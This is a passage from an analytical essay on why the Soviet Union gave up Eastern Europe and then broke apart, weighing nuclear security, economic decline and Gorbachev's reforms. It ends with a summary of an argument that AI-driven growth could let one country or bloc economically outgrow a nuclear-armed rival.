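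The weapons may also have protected Moscow because the United States feared that someone might lose control of them. Late in 1991 that fear led Congress to set aside up to $400 million to help secure and dismantle Soviet nuclear arms. The warheads ended up under Russian control instead of spreading among the successor states, and Russia kept the Soviet seat on the United Nations Security Council and the Soviet place in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Budjeryn, in *Structure Amid Change*, credits the stabilising influence of the existing nuclear order for this outcome. A rival that wants a single responsible owner for thousands of warheads has a reason to want that owner's government to survive. This benefit comes from the danger of theft or accident, so it does not depend on the ability to retaliate.

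### Why the buffer lost its value

The political scientists Daniel Deudney and John Ikenberry looked for the foreign causes of Gorbachev's change of course in *The International Sources of Soviet Change* (1991/92). They restated their position in *Pushing and pulling* (2011), starting from the observation that Gorbachev's government faced a very different security environment from earlier Soviet governments. Nuclear weapons had freed it from the fear that an enemy would seize its territory. They had also made Soviet expansion too damaging to be worthwhile, and military parity with the West added to Moscow's sense of security. More of the surrounding states were non-aggressive than in the past. The danger of nuclear war also gave both superpowers strong reasons to cooperate.

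As a buffer, Eastern Europe gave the Soviet Union distance and time, since an invading army would have had to fight its way across Poland before reaching Soviet soil. But Poland was no protection against a nuclear attack, because missiles could fly over it in minutes. If the threat of retaliation also deterred a land invasion, the buffer added little protection against that either. Expansion had also become too dangerous, so Eastern Europe lost most of its value as a base for an advance westward.

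The argument contains two psychological claims. A leader who feels safe behind an arsenal can risk making concessions, and a leader who fears nuclear war has a motive to make them. The two are compatible, and both favour accommodation. But the extensive evidence that Gorbachev feared nuclear war does not show that he felt safe without Poland.

Deudney and Ikenberry do not think the weapons were enough on their own. In *The end of the Cold War after 20 years* (2011), their introduction to a collection of rival explanations, they describe Gorbachev's outlook as an unexpected mixture of liberal internationalism and progressive Marxism, and argue that he needed it to recognise how the Soviet position had changed. They think the outcome also depended on Ronald Reagan, who came to see nuclear danger much as Gorbachev did, against the conventional view in both countries' security establishments.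 They reject the claim that Reagan's military build-up forced Moscow to give in. In their view, the build-up hardly changed the real balance of power, but both sides learned from it how dangerous the rivalry had become.

The 2011 restatement even calls both leaders anomalies, whose opportunity disappeared almost as quickly as it had arisen. That makes the case hard to generalise from. If a safe retreat depended on two unusual men being in office together, other declining nuclear powers may not retreat in the same way.

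Another political scientist, Kenneth Oye, made a related argument in an essay subtitled "Morphological and Behavioral Adaptations to the Nuclear Peace?" A morphological adaptation is a change in how a state is organised at home, and a behavioural one is a change in how it acts abroad. When major war is likely, a government that loosens its control of the economy or shrinks its army risks an enemy attack during the disruption. A nuclear peace reduces this risk, which makes both domestic reform and foreign concessions safer. On this account, the arsenal also helped make perestroika, Gorbachev's programme of domestic reform, possible.

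### A margin of safety that did not change

Brooks and Wohlforth attribute the retreat mainly to economic decline and say nuclear weapons only provided "a margin of safety" that made it easier to accept. They point out that the weapons changed little in the later 1980s, so they cannot explain why Moscow became interested in retrenchment then. Their footnote on the subject cites Deudney and Ikenberry, and Oye, but gives no Soviet testimony for the claim.

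The logic of the footnote is sound, but it may understate how much the margin mattered. Something that stays constant can still determine whether a change elsewhere has any effect. Suppose that a government keeps its buffer as long as

p × D + V > C

where *p* is the chance of an invasion, *D* is the damage that the buffer would prevent if the invasion came, *V* is everything else the buffer is worth, such as prestige and trade, and *C* is the cost of holding it. To take invented numbers, let *D* be 100 and *V* be 5, and let the cost rise from 5 to 12. If the chance of invasion is 10 per cent, the buffer is worth 15, and the government keeps it before and after the rise. If nuclear weapons cut the chance to 1 per cent, the buffer is worth only 6, so the government keeps it at first and gives it up when the cost rises. The weapons are the same throughout the second case, yet the higher cost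 leads to retreat only because the weapons are there.

The arsenal may have contributed to the loss of the Soviet empire by removing one of the main reasons for fighting to keep it. By the 1980s the other reasons for bearing the empire's cost were weak, since the allies took subsidised oil and sent back poor manufactured goods.

If the cost rose to 20, the government would give up the empire with or without the weapons. How much the margin of safety contributed to the retreat therefore depends on how expensive the empire had become. The more convincing Brooks and Wohlforth's account of that expense is, the less the arsenal is needed to explain the retreat.

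Earlier Soviet behaviour also fits the argument poorly. In 1968, when the Soviet Union already had several hundred intercontinental missiles, it invaded Czechoslovakia to stop a reforming communist government. In 1979, after reaching nuclear parity with the United States, it invaded Afghanistan. Nuclear security evidently did not persuade Brezhnev that positions abroad were expendable. He may have valued them for reasons other than protection from invasion, such as preventing reform in Prague from spreading to other communist countries. Or he and his generals may not have believed that the arsenal made them as safe as the theory implied. Either way, the Soviet Union had a secure arsenal for about two decades before a leader made much use of the safety it provided.

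### Gorbachev did not plan a retreat

If nuclear safety made Gorbachev willing to lose Eastern Europe, he should at some point have expected to lose it. The documents suggest that for several years he didn't. Savranskaya's *The Logic of 1989* dates the change in Soviet policy to Gorbachev's first days in office, when he met the allied leaders in Moscow for Chernenko's funeral in March 1985. His adviser Anatoly Chernyaev later recalled him saying that "kindergarten was over" and that he would not interfere in their countries even if they asked.

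Three months later the newspaper *Pravda* carried an article calling for stricter discipline in the bloc. Its author, a senior official in the party department that dealt with the allies, wrote under a false name. Gorbachev was furious, and he later replaced both the official and his superior with reformers.

Gorbachev still expected the Eastern Europeans to follow a reformed Soviet Union by choice. In June 1986 he told the Politburo that the allies were becoming more independent but were "still drawn to us". He thought the main problem was poor economic integration within the bloc, which looked repairable. Savranskaya finds that he did not regard the allies as a burden at this stage. This is also a problem for the economic explanation, since he renounced the use of force before he had concluded that the empire cost too much.

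Gorbachev loosened control because he thought he could do so and keep the alliance, so his early decisions were probably not an attempt to save money by giving up territory that nuclear weapons had made unnecessary for defense. The security the arsenal provided becomes relevant in 1989, when events proved him wrong and he still did not reverse course. Savranskaya argues that nobody in the leadership seriously considered force at that point. Using force would have destroyed what Gorbachev had achieved at home and with the West, and would probably have ended his career. He and his advisers cared more about joining Europe economically and politically than about keeping a security belt.

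Savranskaya describes this as a new definition of security, based on norms and beliefs that often contradicted military considerations. Deudney and Ikenberry could accept most of that and still ask whether a leader without nuclear weapons could have risked redefining security this way. The question is fair because Gorbachev's vision of a "common European home" required him to trust West Germany and the United States, and trusting them was far less risky for a country that could destroy either one if that trust proved misplaced.

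The desire for reform may also have shaped nuclear policy. Zubok, in *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, describes a dispute among Soviet officials over arms talks. Some wanted to concentrate on missiles, where agreement was most likely. The General Staff and its allies in the foreign ministry worried more that the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan for a missile shield, threatened parity. Gorbachev took neither side at first. According to Zubok, his wish to lead the country out of stagnation shaped how he thought about nuclear weapons and security. He had a domestic reason to believe that the existing arsenal was enough, because otherwise he could not have afforded the reforms. The General Staff's worries suggest that some officials did not yet share his confidence.

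### Waltz on a weaker Russia

Kenneth Waltz, who had argued in 1981 that a state could fall behind and still deter, did not think the Soviet collapse refuted him. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), he calls nuclear weapons the greatest change in how states interact in modern history, perhaps in all of history. But he maintains that they changed how some states provide for their own security without changing the system those states live in. States still have no authority above them, so they have to look after themselves, and the strong still have advantages over the weak. He adds that powerful states often get what they want peacefully, where weaker states fail or have to fight.

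Waltz's theory also held, in Wohlforth's summary, that when two states are far stronger than all the others, neither can gain much from new allies, so their fates depend mostly on how competitive their own political and economic systems are. A Soviet defeat through economic failure fits this account. Waltz's critics can fairly reply that he did not predict it, and that a theory that fits this outcome so easily might have fitted the opposite one too.

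The arsenal did little for Russia's rank. Waltz himself wrote in *The Emerging Structure of International Politics* (1993) that with the waning of Russian power, no country held the United States in check any longer. Russia then still had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads. If those warheads could keep Russia safe but not hold the United States in check, then a secure second strike is not enough to make a state a counterweight to a richer one.

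Waltz expected other countries to restore the balance of power, and he named Germany or a West European state, Japan and China as candidates. More than thirty years later, only China has come close. Monteiro (2012) argues in *We Can Never Study Merely One Thing* that nuclear weapons have removed the need for a global balance of power, so the others may not have needed to. Before 1945, a state that fell far behind had to find allies or rearm because its survival might depend on it. If nuclear weapons protect survival by themselves, a state can tolerate falling behind. Germany and Japan are imperfect examples because they rely on American weapons, but the argument applies directly to Russia in the 1990s.

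### A declining Soviet Union without nuclear weapons

The arsenal's contribution depends on what Moscow would have done without it. If the Soviet Union had never built nuclear weapons, the United States would have kept the atomic monopoly it held until 1949, and a belt of allied territory would have given Moscow little protection against American bombers. The Cold War would then have been different from the start, so a more useful comparison is one in which neither side had nuclear weapons and the Soviet economy still slowed down as it did.

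Great powers in decline have behaved in very different ways. Russia retrenched after losing the Crimean War in 1856. It accepted limits on its forces in the Black Sea, freed the serfs in 1861 and sold Alaska in 1867, although it kept expanding in Central Asia. Britain made friends with several of its rivals around 1900, and it could do so safely because the sea and the world's largest navy made its home islands very hard to invade. Austria-Hungary was in a worse position. Serbia, Romania and Italy all had claims or national kin inside its borders, and its leaders feared that one concession would encourage the next. In 1914 they chose war against Serbia, hoping to stop the decline, but the empire did not survive the war.

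These cases suggest that a declining state retreats more readily when it can see where the retreat will stop. Britain could give ground in the Caribbean without putting Kent at risk, while Austria-Hungary had no such stopping point. Nuclear weapons gave the Soviet Union one, at least against foreign armies, because a state that abandons Warsaw can still credibly threaten to retaliate for an attack on Moscow.

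Japan in 1941 is harder to fit into this pattern, and it complicates Wohlforth's claim that a rational challenger will not start a war if it knows it is much weaker. Japan was an island with a strong navy, but it imported its oil, mostly from the United States. When Washington cut off the supply, Japanese leaders attacked a country whose economy was several times the size of their own, partly because they expected their position to get worse every month. A government in Moscow might have reasoned similarly, even if one calls that reasoning irrational. Wohlforth says that such a war is not an option "especially in a world with nuclear weapons", and the Japanese case shows that much of his argument has to rest on that qualification.

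An older tradition would have defended such a war. Waltz quotes Immanuel Kant's view that a state can injure a weaker neighbour merely by being more powerful, and that where no law stands above states, the neighbour would be justified in attacking. Nuclear weapons do not remove the injury, but they make attacking suicidal.

The political scientist John Mueller doubted that nuclear weapons made so much difference. He concluded in 1988 that they "neither crucially define a fundamental stability nor threaten severely to disturb it". The case for his view is that a third world war fought with tanks and bombers would have been terrible enough to deter anyone who remembered the second, as every Soviet leader before Gorbachev did. The Soviet Union's neighbours to the west had also become peaceful and prosperous, with little to gain from conquest. Deudney and Ikenberry rely on this second point themselves,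 which makes it hard to tell how much of Moscow's safety in 1989 came from its weapons and how much from the character of the West.

Governments can fight hard for possessions that have no defensive value. France fought in Algeria from 1954 to 1962, and Portugal fought in Africa from 1961 to 1974, though these colonies did nothing to protect Paris or Lisbon from invasion. Removing the security motive therefore does not guarantee a peaceful withdrawal.

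Without nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union would probably still have tried to cut its costs, since the economic pressure would have been at least as great. It would have needed a larger conventional army to feel equally safe, and would have had to worry about its long border with China, where the two countries had fought in 1969. But it would have had a much stronger reason to hold East Germany and Poland, and its generals would have had a much better argument for using force in 1981 and 1989. It would most likely have retreated later and with more bloodshed. A deliberate attack on the West still seems unlikely, though more likely than it was when both sides had nuclear weapons.

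### Safe from attack and easier to dislodge

The Soviet case is consistent with the weak version of the nuclear revolution, but it is an easy test because no rival seems to have wanted to attack the Soviet Union's core interests. It also gives some support to one part of the strong version, the claim that military superiority loses much of its political value. The United States did not win Eastern Europe by threatening war, and a large Soviet army in the region did not keep the governments there in power after Moscow decided not to use it.

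The case counts against the other part of the strong version, Jervis's expectation that the status quo would be easy to maintain. A state may keep its outer positions partly because it fears what will happen at home if it loses them. A secure second strike reduces that fear, so the state has less reason to keep the positions when they become expensive. The status quo can then become easier to give up than it would be without the weapons.

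This also weakens Winter-Levy's claim that resolve decides contests between nuclear states more than economic strength does. Soviet resolve to hold Eastern Europe weakened as economic decline made control harder to sustain and nuclear security made withdrawal less dangerous. A richer rival could therefore wait for that resolve to fade instead of having to match it.

The same reasoning does not apply to the Soviet Union's own territory. In January 1991 Soviet troops killed 14 people in Vilnius while trying to stop Lithuania from leaving, so Moscow did not regard every loss as safe. With nuclear weapons, it could be confident that no foreign army would follow a retreat from Berlin, but they gave it no such confidence about the republics, where its own citizens were breaking up the state.

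## The view that domestic politics, not a richer rival, ended the Soviet state

Arguments that a richer rival defeated the Soviet Union usually treat two events as one. Between 1986 and 1989, the Soviet leadership cut its commitments abroad and gave up control of Eastern Europe. In 1991 the union itself broke up, which the same leadership had tried to prevent. Brooks and Wohlforth's economic account covers only the retreat from abroad, so Ukraine's independence needs another explanation.

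The Oxford political scientist Archie Brown (2004), in *The Soviet Union*, also separates the end of the communist system from the end of the state. In his account, the country had abandoned communism by 1989–90, but the state lasted until December 1991. Scholars argue that domestic choices were decisive in the retreat, the end of communist rule and the break-up, but their case is much stronger for the last two.

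### The argument over ideas

Robert English, who wrote a history of the Soviet reformers, contested the economic explanation of the retreat. In *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End* (2002), he accused Brooks and Wohlforth of favouring material causes over the role of the "new thinkers" led by Gorbachev. He agreed that the Soviet empire was badly overextended, that decline was necessary for reform, and that economic necessity was Gorbachev's best argument with sceptical colleagues such as Yegor Ligachev, then the second man in the party. But he denied that decline was sufficient, because in his view most of the leadership had cared little about the country's relative position since the late 1960s and would have carried on without reform indefinitely.

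Brooks and Wohlforth (2002), in *From Old Thinking to New Thinking in Qualitative Research*, answered that they had never called decline a sufficient cause. They had claimed that rising costs made retrenchment the most likely of several possible responses. English had shown that other responses were possible, which nobody disputed, but he had not said how likely they were.

The debate then moved to whether Soviet hard-liners had a different plan. English described one, taken from an interview with General Gareev, the officer who had wanted a crash programme in electronics. In Brezhnev's time, Gareev and his superior, Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, favoured dropping dependent states in the third world, avoiding a costly war in Afghanistan and no longer matching American weapons one for one. Brooks and Wohlforth went back to the interview and found cuts that English had left out, including a smaller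 army, fewer troops in Eastern Europe and no more aircraft carriers. They called this a hard-line version of retrenchment and noted that it went further than Gorbachev's achievements between 1985 and 1988.

They are right that it was retrenchment. But under Gareev's plan, the Soviet Union could have kept censorship and one-party rule, so economic pressure alone does not explain why Gorbachev's version won.

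English also distrusted officials who said afterwards that there had been no alternative, since men like Marshal Yazov owed their posts to Gorbachev. Brooks and Wohlforth are more convincing on this point, because by 1999, when interviewers spoke to these men, nostalgia for Soviet power was growing and they had little to lose by saying there had been one. As defence minister, Yazov had ordered a study of Russian military reforms since the sixteenth century, and the troop cuts after the Crimean War impressed him most.

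Brooks and Wohlforth's treatment of Ligachev is less convincing. He complained that the military budget took 18 per cent of national income, yet he also wanted to preserve the country's military standing. They say he could hold both positions because he never had to choose between them. But as general secretary, he might have put off the choice for years.

The two authors did accept one criticism, that they had not clearly distinguished where the new thinking came from and why it became policy. Their subject was only why it became policy.

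### One reformer in the Politburo

Brown (2010), in *Gorbachev and Perestroika*, bases his case on who was in charge and calls it a myth that the economy left the leadership no option. The economy was stagnating in 1985, but he sees no economic crisis that year, still less a political one, and the dissident movement was weaker than ten or twenty years before. From transcripts, memoirs and interviews, he concludes that Gorbachev was the only reformer by disposition among the voting members of the Politburo. They did not choose him for that reason, and one of them, Heidar Aliev, later said that none of them had known he would be a reformer.

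Someone other than Gorbachev could easily have become general secretary in 1985. Chernenko's circle had drafted speeches and a political programme for Viktor Grishin, the conservative party chief in Moscow. Brown (2021), in *Mikhail Gorbachev*, is sure that no other member of the Politburo at the time would have chosen democratisation.

Brown also argues that the United States was much stronger relative to the Soviet Union in the 1950s and 1960s than in 1985, yet Soviet leaders responded then by building more weapons and, in 1968, by invading Czechoslovakia. In the Politburo transcripts of 1983 and 1984, Brown finds that belligerent American talk and higher military spending under Reagan strengthened the hard line in Moscow.

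Brooks and Wohlforth answered Brown much as they had answered English. They said the consensus they had found was among political leaders, who agreed on the need to shrink the armed forces and spend less on the empire. In their view, Gorbachev would have been quite happy to keep Eastern Europe if its citizens had not organised against their governments, but Moscow was no longer willing to sacrifice as much to hold the region. The leaders of the 1950s had also still expected to catch up.

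None of this explains what Gorbachev did at home. In October 1987 the Politburo argued over whether he could use the phrase "socialist pluralism" in a speech. Anatoly Lukyanov, a party secretary, objected that Communists would not share power with anyone. Gorbachev backed down on some of the wording, but by the next summer he was pushing for contested elections, which a government seeking only to cut the cost of its empire would not have needed.

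### From the budget to the coup

The break-up began with financial trouble. In 1985 Gorbachev restricted the sale of alcohol, although taxes on it brought in a significant part of government revenue. Oil prices collapsed at about the same time, and American Affairs puts the resulting rise in foreign debt at 45 per cent. The fall in oil prices was an external shock, but it would have hurt any large oil exporter, with or without a richer rival.

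The 1987 Law on State Enterprises gave factory managers more freedom while the state went on fixing most prices. Managers used that freedom to refuse government orders and to make fewer, more expensive goods, so output and tax revenue both fell. The historian Chris Miller blames lobbies for much of the damage. He argues that industrial ministries, the arms industry and the farm bureaucracy obstructed Gorbachev's reforms and pushed up spending, and that the government printed money to cover the deficit. Where prices could not rise, buyers with extra money emptied the shops, and enterprises had less and less reason to sell for roubles.

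*The Struggle to Save the Soviet Economy*, a review in Reviews in History of Miller's book of that title, objects that Miller has adopted Gorbachev's own excuse. The main reforms did go into effect, and the review argues that they did the damage themselves. Gorbachev's critics and defenders disagree here about whom to blame, but both sides blame people inside the Soviet Union.

The Communist Party had helped keep the planned economy working. Its regional secretaries coordinated supplies between enterprises, and half the Central Committee's departments dealt with the economy. In the autumn of 1988 Gorbachev abolished nearly all of those departments, and no other body was ready to take over their work. Zubok, in *Collapse*, argues that such misguided reforms deprived the central government of resources and strengthened the separatists.

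Elections weakened the party further. In March 1989 Soviet citizens chose a new legislature with real powers, and party members stood against one another on different platforms. That ended the strict discipline through which Moscow had controlled the republics. A year later the legislature removed the party's monopoly on power from the constitution, and during 1990 the republics elected their own parliaments.

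The political scientist Mark Beissinger (2023), in *Collapse from Inside-Out or Outside-In?*, thinks that Zubok focuses too much on the Kremlin and overlooks popular unrest. Glasnost, Gorbachev's policy of openness, let people voice grievances they had kept quiet for decades, and by the summer of 1989 several revolts were under way at once. Stopping them would have taken massive violence, which most Soviet officials were unwilling to use, and the army resented being used as a police force.

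Then the Eastern European governments fell. Brown notes that seeing independent, non-communist neighbours emboldened the Baltic nations to demand full independence instead of more autonomy. The Soviet retreat abroad was therefore one cause of the break-up, and American wealth contributed indirectly, to the extent that it had helped cause the retreat. By the end of 1990 six republics were openly trying to leave the union, and Ukraine was claiming the right to its own currency and army.

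The union might have survived without Estonia, but not without Russia. In June 1990 the Russian legislature declared sovereignty by 907 votes to 13, asserting that Russian laws took precedence over Soviet ones. Its chairman, Boris Yeltsin, was Gorbachev's bitter rival, and Brown thinks he dealt the union its most decisive blow out of short-term ambition. But Yeltsin's ambition does not explain why 907 deputies voted for the declaration. Beissinger points out that nobody could have imagined Russian sovereignty in 1987, and that politicians of every kind accepted it three years later because glasnost and the protests had changed what the public believed.

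Gorbachev spent much of 1991 negotiating a treaty for a looser union. In August hard-liners put him under house arrest to block the treaty. Their coup collapsed within three days, but the treaty never took effect, and Yeltsin came out of the crisis as the strongest politician in the country.

Zubok gives most weight to the financial crisis, but Beissinger doubts that it mattered that much. Beissinger cites a history of financial crises in 69 countries by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff. Between 1900 and 2011, 46 per cent of those countries had at least one sovereign debt crisis and 94 per cent had a period of runaway inflation. By Beissinger's count, such troubles led to a coup attempt or mass revolt in fewer than 7 per cent of cases, and a break-up is rarer still. His comparison is good evidence that money troubles seldom destroy a state by themselves, but they may still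 do a lot of harm where national movements already exist. Beissinger says that people in southern and eastern Ukraine turned away from Moscow more because of the disorder it had caused than because Kyiv attracted them.

### Could the old system have lasted?

If reform set off the break-up, an unreformed Soviet Union might have lasted much longer. The historian Stephen Kotkin argues this in *Armageddon Averted*, and a review from the Independent Institute calls the condition that Gorbachev was unwilling to accept "lethargic stability." According to Inquiries Journal's *Book Review*, Kotkin thinks the Soviet elite could have kept the system going for decades. Schwarz (2002), in a review also titled *Armageddon Averted*, stresses that the leadership could have used its immense army and security apparatus to hold power at any cost. Brown agrees that a command economy can long outlive its usefulness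 if the police state around it stays intact, as North Korea's has. A commentary in the Los Angeles Times (1991), published two days before the Soviet flag came down, was more cautious and estimated that the old system could have lasted until the end of the century.

If Grishin had become general secretary in March 1985, he would probably have kept the alcohol revenue, kept the factories under central orders and held no contested elections. He would then have avoided much of the later budget deficit, and there would have been no elected republican parliaments to declare sovereignty. But he would still have faced the fall in oil prices, the war in Afghanistan and the subsidies to Eastern Europe. Oil stayed fairly cheap until about 2000, so his government would have had to cut consumption, military spending or aid to allies for about fifteen years.

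The Soviet Union's allies look like its weak point. Cutting their subsidies would have risked another Polish crisis, and during the last one, in 1981, Andropov had already said that he would not send troops into Poland. An unreformed leadership might well have lost part of Eastern Europe while keeping the union whole. In *Explaining the End of the Cold War*, Suri (2002) reaches a similar judgement from a different argument. He thinks neither the collapse nor the end of the Cold War was inevitable, but some major change in great-power politics was almost unavoidable.

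Beissinger complains that Zubok offers little evidence for his counterfactuals, in which a better economic plan saves the union. The counterfactual in which the union stagnates but survives has the same weakness. Survival for another fifteen years seems plausible, because nothing visible in 1985 threatened the state's control of its territory, but survival for several decades is closer to a guess. On either estimate, the Soviet Union would have kept falling behind, but its collapse in 1991 depended on a decision to reform.

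### Was reform a response to falling behind?

An obvious objection is that Gorbachev reformed because his country was losing. He had visited Western Europe in the 1970s and come home asking, "Why do we live worse than in other developed countries?" Aleksandr Yakovlev, one of his closest allies, returned from ten years as ambassador to Canada more critical of the Soviet system. Brown reports both facts and includes the economic slowdown in what prompted reform. He rejects the claim that Western strength forced Moscow to reform, but he thinks Western democracies mattered a great deal simply by existing as a better alternative. If he is right, a richer rival can harm a state without putting any pressure on it.

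Anderson (2002), in *Decline and Fall*, criticises Kotkin for emphasising the reformers' idealism and thinks the elite's interest in saving itself mattered more. That would make reform closer to a forced response. *The End of the Story?*, an essay in The Nation on Brown's work, instead argues that Russia abandoned communism mainly because Gorbachev stopped believing in it, and calls the influence of foreign wealth and freedom "a secondary factor at best".

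China is a useful test because it was much poorer than the Soviet Union and its leaders also responded with reform. They freed markets but kept the party's monopoly on power. Gorbachev knew about their success and, according to Miller, used it as a trump card against opponents of markets. Yet he put political reform first, and admitted in 2010 that "in the heat of political battles we lost sight of the economy".

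Gorbachev could not simply have copied China. About 80 per cent of Chinese people lived in the countryside, where families had farmed for themselves before, and the Cultural Revolution had weakened the officials who might have resisted reform. Soviet ministries were far more entrenched, and Gorbachev may have hoped that elections would help him bypass them. Even so, he could have tried market reforms while keeping the censors and the police. Both communist governments saw that they were behind the West, but they chose very different remedies. Being behind therefore helps explain why Gorbachev reformed, but not why he chose the contested elections that did so much to break up the union.

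### How much this leaves to the rival

These readings differ in what they imply would have happened if the United States had been no richer than the Soviet Union. In Brooks and Wohlforth's account, Moscow would have had much less reason to retrench. The new thinkers English describes would have held many of the same beliefs, but Gorbachev's best argument to Ligachev would have been much weaker. In Brown's account, Gorbachev would have had one less reason to reform, though he might have done it anyway. The lobbies Miller describes would still have run up a deficit, and the Baltic nations, which Stalin annexed in 1940, would still have wanted to leave.

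According to bne IntelliNews, Zubok himself lists American superiority among five causes of the collapse and holds that none could have destroyed the Soviet Union alone. American superiority was probably the largest single cause of the Soviet retreat abroad. It contributed much less to the break-up, and mostly indirectly, through Gorbachev's decision to reform and the example of a free Eastern Europe.

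A comparison of communist states supports the second judgement. The Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia were the three federations divided along national lines, and all had broken apart by January 1993. Yugoslavia did so even though it belonged to neither bloc and was not competing with the United States. Poland, Hungary, Bulgaria and Romania also gave up communism, but stayed whole. Three federations are a small sample, but a country's internal structure seems to predict break-up better than how far it lagged behind the West.

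The foreign retreat offers no such comparison, because no other communist superpower was in decline. Suppose one theory gives an 80 per cent chance that a Soviet government in that position would retrench, and another gives 40 per cent because it requires a reformer to reach the top. Someone who began undecided between them should, after seeing the retreat, give the first theory a probability of

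80 / (80 + 40) = 67 per cent

Someone who first gave it a 25 per cent chance should raise that only to 40 per cent. Brooks and Wohlforth try to overcome this problem by testing many smaller predictions within the one case, including predictions about what hard-liners believed and when the cuts came. Historians can learn a lot about motives from this method. Brooks and Wohlforth admit that documents still in closed archives may undermine their findings, but the archives hold no record of what Grishin would have done.

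## The view that AI could let one country outgrow a nuclear-armed rival

The CIA's figures imply that before 1985 the Soviet economy was falling behind the American one so slowly that its relative size would have taken about 70 years to halve. For AI to halve another nuclear power's relative size within a few years, the leading country's economy would have to grow at rates that no rich country has ever sustained.

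In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought argues that AI could let one country outgrow a nuclear-armed rival. He draws on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's concept of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination. Davidson asks whether a country could gain such a lead through economic growth alone, rather than by the more obvious military route, without acting aggressively towards anyone or breaking any international norms.

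He calls his conclusions tentative. He sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader, and he does not use the Soviet case. In his model, a nuclear-armed rival is an economy like any other. His argument is therefore about how far and how fast such a rival could fall behind, not about what its weapons would let it keep.

### Why growth might speed up

In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. Growth of this kind keeps economies in the same rank order. If American output is eight times Britain's and both economies grow at the same percentage rate, American output will still be eight times Britain's in a century.

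Davidson expects AGI to change this by automating physical work as well as office work. A rich country today can spend extra income on machines, but it cannot buy more workers, so each new machine has fewer people to run it. Once machines can do the work, the country can spend its output on chips and robots, which act as extra labour. They produce more output, which pays for still more labour.

This loop would raise the growth rate but would not necessarily make it keep rising. If twice as many robots and factories produce exactly twice as much, the economy grows at a high but steady rate. Growth becomes superexponential, meaning that the percentage rate itself rises over time, only if the larger economy also improves its technology faster, so that each new robot is more productive than the last. Davidson relies on the new loop working together with older ones that improve technology in this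 way. The economists Trammell and Korinek, who reviewed the theoretical models, find that fully automating production would raise the growth rate dramatically even without automated research. Automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone.

### The equation with numbers in it

Davidson illustrates the argument with a hyperbolic equation:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k × Y0 × t)

Here *Y0* is an economy's starting output, *t* is the number of years, and *k* is a constant, the same for every country, that sets how strongly an economy's size affects its growth rate. The growth rate at any moment is *k* times current output, so an economy that doubles in size also doubles its growth rate.

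Suppose the world consists of two blocs that do not trade with each other or copy each other's technology. One starts with an output of 60 and the other with 40, and *k* is 0.0005.

| Years | Larger bloc: output | Larger bloc: growth | Smaller bloc: output | Smaller bloc: growth | Larger bloc's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 3% | 40 | 2% | 60% |
| 20 | 150 | 7.5% | 67 | 3.3% | 69% |
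| 30 | 600 | 30% | 100 | 5% | 86% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 300% | 118 | 5.9% | 98% |

If both blocs had grown exponentially at the same rate, the larger one would have stayed at 60 per cent throughout.

Most of the change comes late, with the larger bloc gaining 9 percentage points in the first 20 years and 12 in the last three. Its output takes almost 17 years to double, then about 8 years to double again, then about 4. The equation gives infinite output four months after the last row of the table. That is impossible, so the equation can only describe growth as it approaches some limit. Davidson's conclusion requires output to double every couple of years before growth reaches that limit. He thinks it plausible that labour and infrastructure could eventually double in weeks.

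The two blocs are following the same path, with the smaller one about 17 years behind. That delay stays constant, but the gap in output widens as the leader's growth speeds up. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) compares this to a descent in the Tour de France, where a fixed gap in time between cyclists becomes a growing gap in distance, even if they all pedal equally hard. In Davidson's example, a country whose output is 50 per cent larger than its rival's is 14 years ahead at today's growth of about 3 per cent. If output later doubles every two years, those 14 years amount to seven doublings, and the leader's economy is 128 times the size of its rival's.

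The smaller bloc's growth keeps accelerating, unlike that of the Soviet economy in the early 1980s, and its output almost triples in 33 years, but it could not keep up in an arms race. If the larger bloc spent 5 per cent of its output on its armed forces, the smaller one would have to spend 7.5 per cent of its own to match it at the start, 11 per cent after 20 years, 30 per cent after 30 and more than 200 per cent after 33. It would have to attempt this only if it doubted its nuclear deterrent.

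The numbers in this example are invented, and nobody has estimated *k* from data. The same events would take a century if *k* were smaller and a decade if it were larger.

### Why a bloc needs more than half of world output

The equation makes each country's growth depend only on its own output, but countries trade. Davidson accepts that this changes the argument, because growth then depends on the size of the trading bloc. The United States produces about 25 per cent of world output. If the other countries all traded with one another, they would form a bloc of 75 per cent and outgrow the United States. With the same *k* as before, the American share would fall to 10 per cent in 20 years.

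The United States might try to escape this through separate deals with members of the larger bloc. Davidson doubts this would work, because a country whose share will shrink towards zero without a deal has little to bargain with. The natural deal would split the gains so that everyone's share stayed the same. He adds that the United States has traded for a century without ending up with most of the world's output.

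Above 50 per cent, the bargaining position reverses. A country or bloc of that size could refuse to trade and still outgrow everyone else, so it could insist on terms that preserved its lead.

Davidson sees several ways for a country or coalition to pass half of world output. A lead in AI might raise the American share far enough. China might get there instead, especially if building superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) takes a massive industrial effort. The United States and its allies already produce just over half by the shares he lists: 25 per cent for the United States, 15 for the European Union, 4 for Japan, 3 for Britain, 2 for Canada and 1.5 for Australia, or 50.5 per cent in total. Without Canada the coalition would fall short, although he could have counted other allies, such as South Korea.

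To outgrow one particular nuclear power, a leader would need to belong to a larger trading bloc than its rival's and persuade the other members to keep the rival out, but it would not need half of world output. The Soviet Union was in roughly the rival's position in the 1980s, largely cut off from a much richer Western bloc. Russia could fairly easily end up there again. China would be much harder to exclude because it produces about a fifth of world output and is a major trading partner of most of the countries that would have to shut it out.

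### Self-sufficiency and the fear of a precedent

No country makes everything it needs. Making advanced chips takes many steps in different countries, and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. If the United States suddenly stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what ASML knows before it could produce more chips. Davidson imagines that a complete break in trade might cut output to a third of its previous level in every country. Because every country's output would fall by the same proportion, a leader with more than half of world output before the break would still have more than half afterwards and would go on to outgrow the others.

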